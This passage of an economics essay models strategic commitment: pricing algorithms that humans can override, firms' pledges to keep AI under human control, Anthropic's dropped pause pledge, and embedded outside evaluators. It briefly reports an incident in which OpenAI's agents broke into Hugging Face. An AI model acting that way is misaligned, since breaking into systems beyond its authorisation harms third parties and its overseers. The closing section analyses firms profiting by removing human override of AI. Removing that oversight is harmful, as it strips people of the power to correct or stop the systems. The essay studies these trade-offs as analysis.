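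The retailers' prices fit the model's prediction that slower firms charge more. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 per cent more. But the retailers differed in other ways that could affect prices, and technology probably explains only part of the gap. Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the data and estimated that unequal pricing technology raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent, and reduced consumer surplus by 4 per cent.

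Evidence from petrol stations is mixed. According to Brown and MacKay, Byrne and colleagues (2025) studied a retailer that could no longer track competitors' prices quickly after a legal settlement, and found that differences in speed between retailers raise prices. But Brown and MacKay also cite a study of German stations by Assad and colleagues, which found higher prices in two-station markets only when both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. That fits collusion, or commitment by both stations, better than it fits an advantage for one.

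Brown and MacKay's 2025 paper shows how much more a fast firm can gain if it also commits to a rule. Suppose the fast café's program charges 36.70 as long as the slow café charges 38.90, and otherwise responds at once with its most profitable price. The slow café can earn 452 by charging 38.90, and no other price would earn it more. The fast café then earns about 553, more than the 506 that each would earn if they colluded as equals.

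The slow café does not need to be far-sighted or willing to collude. In one extension of the model, it does not know about the rule and tries different prices to see what they earn. It learns to charge more because the fast café undercuts it whenever it charges less.

This rule works only if the fast café is committed to it. Once the slow café has set its price at 38.90, the fast one could earn about 593 by cutting its own to 32.20. If the slow café expected that, it would not charge 38.90. Speed makes the fast firm's threat possible, but it also makes the rule easier to abandon. If the firm that commits to a rule is no faster than its rival, the rival gets most of the benefit.

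### When a person can override the algorithm

In these models, the owner doesn't override the program. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested what happens when the owner can. They assigned 300 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam equally to three versions of a pricing game. In the first, participants set all prices themselves. In the second, they could let an algorithm set binding prices for a whole game. In the third, they could use the same algorithm but override its price in any round.

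Two sellers competed for 60 customers, who would pay up to 4 and bought from whoever was cheaper. If both charged 4, each earned 120 per round. The algorithm started at 4 and stayed there as long as the other seller did. If the other seller deviated, the algorithm charged 1 until both had charged 1 in the same round, then returned to 4. After practicing against the algorithm, participants played five games, each against a new opponent and with a 95 per cent chance of continuing after every round.

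| | No algorithm | Algorithm's price binds | Participant can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who adopted the algorithm | n/a | 53% | 82% |
| Average market price, first game | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Average market price, last game | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |

Participants were much more willing to use the algorithm when they could override it, and they overrode it often. When it recommended a price of 4, they followed it between half and four fifths of the time, depending on the game. When it recommended 1, they charged more in at least about a third of cases. They may have meant this as a conciliatory gesture, but it prolonged the low prices, because the algorithm would not recommend 4 again until both sellers had charged 1.

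The binding algorithm raised prices only at first. In about half the markets, only one seller had adopted it, and many of the rival sellers exploited its predictability. They undercut it by charging 3, charged 1 in the next round to reset it, and then undercut it again. This earned them an average of 105 per round, less than the 120 they would have earned by always charging 4, but it left their opponents with about 15. Normann and colleagues conclude that these participants wanted to do better than their opponents, even if they earned less themselves.

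Participants who had adopted the algorithm and met this strategy earned about 21 per round, compared with 90 in other markets where only they had adopted it. Many stopped using the algorithm in later games, although participants still earned more with it on average. Against an opponent who had adopted it, participants earned 120 with the algorithm and 95 without it. Against an opponent who had not, they earned 57 with it and 50 without it. These averages are only a rough guide, because participants chose whether to adopt the algorithm, and those who did may have been more cooperative to begin with.

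The experiment also gives some evidence on whether competitors can recognize a commitment from behavior alone. After each game, participants estimated the chance that their opponent had used the algorithm. When the algorithm's prices were binding, the average estimate was 81 per cent if the opponent had used it and 38 per cent if not. When participants could override it, the estimates were 59 and 46 per cent, so adopting the algorithm was a much weaker sign of how an opponent would behave.

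The power to override therefore reduced sellers' earnings, because the pricing rule works only if a competitor can count on it. Sellers earned 120 each per round when both had adopted the binding algorithm, but 69 when both had adopted the version they could override. Customers benefited from the override option, paying about 2.5 instead of 4.

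## Commitments to keep AI systems under human control

Sellers in the experiment by Normann and colleagues earned less when they could override their pricing algorithm. Under a rule of *human control*, people must approve what an AI system does or be able to override or stop it. Such a rule preserves the power to override, and it usually also costs money. A firm may accept the cost because the law requires the rule or to protect people outside the firm. The rule can also raise profit, but only if rivals, customers or employees respond in ways that earn the firm more than the rule costs.

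### What the rule costs and what it changes

Some of the cost of keeping AI systems under human control does not vary with sales. A safety team of fixed size gives the firm no reason to change its price or output, so rivals don't respond, and profit falls by exactly what the firm pays for the team. But if a person must check every order before an AI system completes it, each unit costs more to supply. The firm then charges more or produces less, and rivals respond.

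Checking every order makes the manager charge more, as the café owner's contract for restraint did. But the contract only made the manager set prices as if costs were higher, whereas the checkers' wages are a real expense.

The table shows how a small real cost affects profits in the two running examples, where each firm starts with a profit of 400 under quantity competition or 450 under price competition. The figures are rates of change in profit per 1 added to the first firm's unit cost.

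| | Quantity competition | Price competition |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on the first firm | −20.0 | −30.0 |
| Effect of the rival's response | −6.7 | +2.0 |
| Total effect on the first firm | −26.7 | −28.0 |
| Effect on the rival | +13.3 | +8.0 |
| Effect on each firm if both bear the cost | −13.3 | −20.0 |

Under quantity competition, the first firm sells 20 units, so it loses 20 directly. It also cuts its output, so the rival produces a third of a unit more, which costs the first firm another 6.7. Under price competition, the café sells 30 meals and loses 30 directly. Its higher price leads the rival to charge about 0.13 more, which brings back customers worth 2 to the café.

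A real cost per unit therefore lowers profit in both cases. Human control can recover its cost through the rival's response only under price competition, and only if it changes the firm's conduct at almost no real cost. Suppose a rule makes the café's manager act as if each meal cost 1 more. The rival's response adds about 2 to the café's profit, and every 0.01 of real cost per meal subtracts 0.30, so the rule raises profit only if its real cost is less than about 0.07 per meal. Even the best contract for restraint gained the café owner only 2 in total.

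Delay might meet this condition. If a person had to approve every price change, the café would change its prices less often than a rival whose software changed prices without approval. The café that could change its price only once a week earned 452 instead of 450, so it would gain from requiring approvals if they cost less than 2.

### When the rival adopts the rule too

If both firms take on the cost, each loses 13.3 under quantity competition and 20 under price competition, compared with 26.7 and 28 for a firm that takes it on alone. A firm that expects its rival to follow therefore has less to fear from going first. But it still loses, and the rival has no reason to follow, because adopting the rule would cost the rival about as much as it cost the first firm.

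That changes if human control prevents accidents that hurt both firms, for example by frightening customers away from AI products. Suppose each firm that operates without the rule imposes an expected loss of L on each of them, and the rule adds 1 to unit costs. Under quantity competition, a firm that adopts the rule alone pays about 26.7 and saves L. If both adopt it, each pays about 13.3 and saves 2L. When L is between 6.7 and 26.7, both firms would gain from a joint rule, but neither would adopt it alone.

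A conditional commitment could help in that range. Each firm could bind itself to keep people in control for as long as the other did, much as the owners in Fershtman, Judd and Kalai's model could each commit to a low output if the other did the same. Each firm would need a way to check whether the other was complying, and safety procedures inside a company are harder to check than a price.

### A firm that is behind in a race

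In the earlier race for a prize of 100, the laggard gained by visibly committing to spend less, because the leader then spent less too. A commitment to human control could have the same effect if it limited the firm's spending, for instance by capping the size of the AI systems it trained.

Many such rules would instead make the firm's spending less productive, because researchers would have to wait for approval. Such a rule hurts the laggard, even though the laggard gains by spending less. Suppose the rule makes each unit of the laggard's effort count for a tenth less. When both firms choose their effort at the same time, the leader cuts its spending from 22.2 to 21.4, but the laggard's payoff still falls from 11.1 to 9.6. If only the leader adopts the rule, its payoff falls from 44.4 to 41.3.

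In its 2018 charter, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

In the race example, a laggard that drops out without compensation loses its 11.1. The leader then wins the whole prize with almost no effort, so it could give the laggard up to about 55 and still be better off. A promise to stop competing could therefore benefit both sides if they agreed on a share beforehand. OpenAI left such terms to case-by-case agreements and would also judge whether the other project was safe enough, so a leader could not be sure enough that OpenAI would withdraw to cut its own spending.

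### Customers who cannot check for themselves

A firm may also gain by binding itself if its customers notice, even when no rival does, though this mechanism differs from strategic delegation. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, explain why a selfish founder would set up an organization whose profits he may not keep. They argue that customers often pay first and find out about quality later, when no court can establish whether the seller cut corners. Parents who pay for child care in advance, for example, worry that the provider will hire cheaper, less competent staff, so they will pay more to a founder who cannot keep the savings.

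In the model, the founder first sells one unit at a price that depends on the quality buyers expect, then chooses the actual quality, q, at a cost of c(q). He loses b for each point that quality falls below an ideal, because his reputation suffers or because he cares about his customers. A for-profit founder keeps the remaining cash. A non-profit founder must spend it on perquisites, such as better offices or longer vacations, and values each dollar of these at d, which is less than 1.

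The for-profit founder raises quality until

c′(q) = b,

and the non-profit founder raises it until

d × c′(q) = b.

The non-profit founder gains less than a for-profit founder from each dollar saved on quality, so he chooses a higher quality. Buyers expect this and pay him more.

Suppose c(q) is q²/2, b is 4, d is 0.8 and the ideal quality is 6. Buyers will pay 40 for ideal quality and 8 less for each point below it. A for-profit founder chooses a quality of 4 and charges 24. He has 16 after costs and loses 8 for falling two points short, which leaves 8. A non-profit founder chooses a quality of 5 and charges 32. He has 19.5 after costs to spend on perquisites, which are worth 15.6 to him, and loses 4 for falling one point short, which leaves 11.6. A completely selfish founder would therefore choose non-profit status.

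He would choose a for-profit firm if buyers cared less about quality. If they deducted only 3 for each missing point, he would get 18 from a for-profit firm and 15.6 from a non-profit. The commitment is also less attractive when the business is more profitable. If buyers still deducted 8 per point but paid 20 more at every quality, he would get 28 from a for-profit firm and 27.6 from a non-profit, because he would give up more cash by choosing the non-profit. Glaeser and Shleifer therefore expect few very profitable firms to be non-profits.

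An AI company's customers have a similar problem, because a business that lets an AI agent into its accounts cannot easily tell how well the developer tested the agent or how closely people supervise it. If customers would pay 2 more per unit for a product under human control, and control cost 1 per unit, the firm would be in the same position as one whose unit cost had fallen by 1. In the running examples, its profit would rise at a rate of 26.7 or 28. If the rival did the same, each firm's profit would rise at a rate of only 13.3 or 20. Imitation therefore reduces the first firm's gain, whereas the restrained café owner gained because his rival followed him.

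The mechanism has limits. Customers pay for protection against harm to themselves, but may pay little to protect strangers from a cyberattack or an engineered disease. Firms also have other ways to win trust. Glaeser and Shleifer note that diamond sellers do not need to be non-profits, because the Gemological Institute of America can certify the stones. The institute is itself a non-profit, presumably in part to assure buyers that sellers cannot easily corrupt it. Glaeser and Shleifer think reputation and competition protect quality well enough for most goods.

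A limit on profit also doesn't guarantee that a firm will do what its customers want. Glaeser (2002), *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, argues that non-profit boards answer to almost no one outside the organization, so non-profits tend to drift towards the wishes of their elite workers, such as doctors in hospitals and professors in universities. He finds that they still perform their basic missions reasonably well, probably because they have to compete for customers and donors. By the same reasoning, an AI company that gave up some of its profit motive might follow the wishes of its leading researchers, who could want more human control or less.

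Milne and Kelsey also describe a model by Levin and Tadelis (2005) in which partnerships can earn trust by hiring fewer but better workers than ordinary firms. Customers who cannot judge the quality of a service prefer to buy it from a partnership, which can make partnerships more profitable. In both models, the firm's constitution changes what customers expect, and the higher price may cover the cost of the restriction.

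### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies have also made public commitments, and some of these have since come under competitive pressure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

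Rivals could read the pledge but would have had trouble telling when it applied. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it explained that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. In such cases Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

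The pledge was also easy to reverse, because Anthropic wrote the policy and could rewrite it without owing a penalty to anyone outside the company. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. This process makes a hasty change harder, but the people who decide are all part of Anthropic's own governance.

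Competition was one reason for the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed the ambiguous thresholds, slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND called the strictest level of security for AI models "currently not possible" and said that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

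Anthropic kept the pledge while the safeguards it required were practical. It introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost. Before it reached the levels it thought it might be unable to manage alone, it gave up the promise to pause. A competitor could have foreseen this by asking what Anthropic would gain from amending the policy, just as the seller in Schelling's example could foresee that the buyer would pay more than he said he would.

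Anthropic counts rivals' imitation among the pledge's successes. It writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies later added filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. This suggests some influence on rivals, but a company gives up little by copying a framework until the framework requires it to stop something. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks, so companies that still have them are not necessarily responding to Anthropic.

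The episode also doesn't show how rivals would respond to a real pause. Anthropic worries that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it says this has not yet happened. Its prediction resembles the quantity example, where a firm that cuts output gives its rival room to expand.

Dropping the pledge may have made other promises less believable. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. If customers and rivals judge the industry as a whole, a company that breaks its word also damages the credibility of competitors that would have kept theirs.

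### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced the pledge with narrower commitments, some of which depend on what competitors do. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

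Anthropic would hold back only when competitors were least able to take advantage, which limits how much it would lose. But the promise gives competitors no reason to hold back themselves, since they can end the delay by catching up. In the race example, a leader earns the most by committing to more effort, so the promise looks more like a sacrifice for safety than a way to make money.

Another commitment is closer to an exchange of restraint. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make strong arguments that risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their risk reduction, and to delay its own work until it does. This gives competitors some reason to improve their safety, because doing so helps to trigger Anthropic's obligation. But a single careless competitor is enough to keep that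 obligation from arising. Anthropic also decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell.

### Outside evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic committed on its own to the first step of his plan, giving independent evaluators the same access to its systems that employees have. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that his company would do the same.

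A month later, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. A second evaluator, SecureBio, has less access and needs approval to publish.

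OpenAI announced its own program on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, but it fell short of what Altman had promised. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but also concludes that the program does not meet Altman's commitment.

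Unlike the pause pledge, evaluators make a company's conduct more visible. They can also disclose the limits of their own work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. With that information, a competitor or customer can judge how much to trust a favorable report.

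The arrangements are still easy to end. Apollo's team will work at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. OpenAI would face no penalty for letting either lapse, although people would notice. The companies also choose their evaluators, who may hope to be invited back.

The evaluators' main power is to report what they find. None of the published terms described here lets them stop a training run, so their presence alone does not commit a company to human control or to a slower pace. Their presence could make another commitment credible, because outsiders would learn if the company broke it. Hosting a few evaluators costs a large company little, but the risk of leaked trade secrets may be a greater concern. According to CNA, that risk was why both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers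 could publish.

OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, since Altman made his promise in answer to Amodei's, but it also had other reasons to act. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the summer's incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, a lawsuit by the state of California, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which OpenAI had agreed to independent assessments. OpenAI itself linked the program to the accord. These pressures might have produced a similar program without Anthropic's example, which may have affected only the program's form and timing.

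Anthropic may also have had investors in mind. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the company had confidentially filed a draft for a possible share listing. Investors might value a reputation for caution or fear that caution will reduce revenue, so the filing does not establish a motive.

### Recruits as the audience

Amodei believes that responsible practices spread mainly because they attract people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new recruits to let the companies they had turned down know which practice had brought them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have the same effect, and calls the process a "Race to the Top".

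If skilled researchers will work for less at a company they trust, or will only work at such a company, that company would have a commercial advantage, and the savings could pay for some human control. Glaeser and Shleifer similarly argue that staff at non-profits have less reason to fear that the owner will cut their pay once they have invested years in the job.

But if the process works as Amodei describes, the advantage does not last. Rivals adopt the practice to compete for the same recruits, so it no longer distinguishes Anthropic. The industry becomes safer, and Anthropic still bears its share of the cost. It can stay ahead only by adopting new practices faster than rivals copy the old ones. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission, which suggests he does not expect each such choice to pay for itself.

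*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* offers another reading of Amodei's evidence. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate its importance. He also objects that Anthropic races to build more powerful AI to lead on safety, and so encourages its rivals to race on both capabilities and safety. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards.

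Testing whether such a commitment raises profit would require comparing the change in a company's sales, wages and recruitment after the commitment with the change at similar companies that made none. Neither Amodei's account of recruiting nor Anthropic's review of its policy makes this comparison. The earlier experiments and pay studies do not measure this effect either, because they tested sales bonuses and pricing rules.

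### The case for giving up control

A rival may respond to a firm's restraint. If human control adds to the cost of each unit, the effects in the table above are reversed for a firm that removes it. Under quantity competition, a firm that saves 20 in direct costs gains 26.7, because its rival cuts output. It would therefore be willing to spend more on automating away its human checks than the checks had cost. Under price competition, it would still gain, but slightly less than it saved.

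Human control can also reduce a firm's profit even when it adds no expense. In the quantity example, an owner gained 50 by delegating to a manager who pursued sales, provided the rival believed the manager would stay in charge. If the delegate is an AI system that people can override, the rival will doubt this, as he would doubt a contract that could be secretly rewritten. An owner who publicly gave up the power to intervene would remove that doubt and could gain the full 50.

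The leader in the race example has a similar reason, because it gained by committing to so much effort that the laggard dropped out. A company that was ahead might make this kind of commitment by letting AI systems run its research without waiting for people, at a pace people could not follow. It would gain more if this also made its research cheaper or faster.

Giving up human control works as a commitment only if it is hard to reverse. An owner who can reinstall the override next week has not made a commitment, but one that has dismissed its reviewers and rebuilt its operations around unsupervised systems might take months to go back. The commitment also pays only if rivals retreat, which the managers in the Berlin experiment mostly refused to do. In the quantity example, it no longer pays if accidents from running without human control bring an expected loss of more than 50 from lawsuits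 or lost customers.

If both owners give up control to aggressive systems, each earns only 288. A rule requiring both to keep people in charge could restore the 400 each earned without delegation, as long as those people overrode the systems in pursuit of profit and each owner expected the other's people to do the same. Both firms would be better off even if the rule added up to 9 to the unit cost of 40. Customers would be worse off in this model, since with an added cost of 9 the price would be 66 instead of 52. A competition authority would therefore want evidence that the rule prevented harm the model leaves out.

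Neither owner would keep control alone, since that would leave him with 225.
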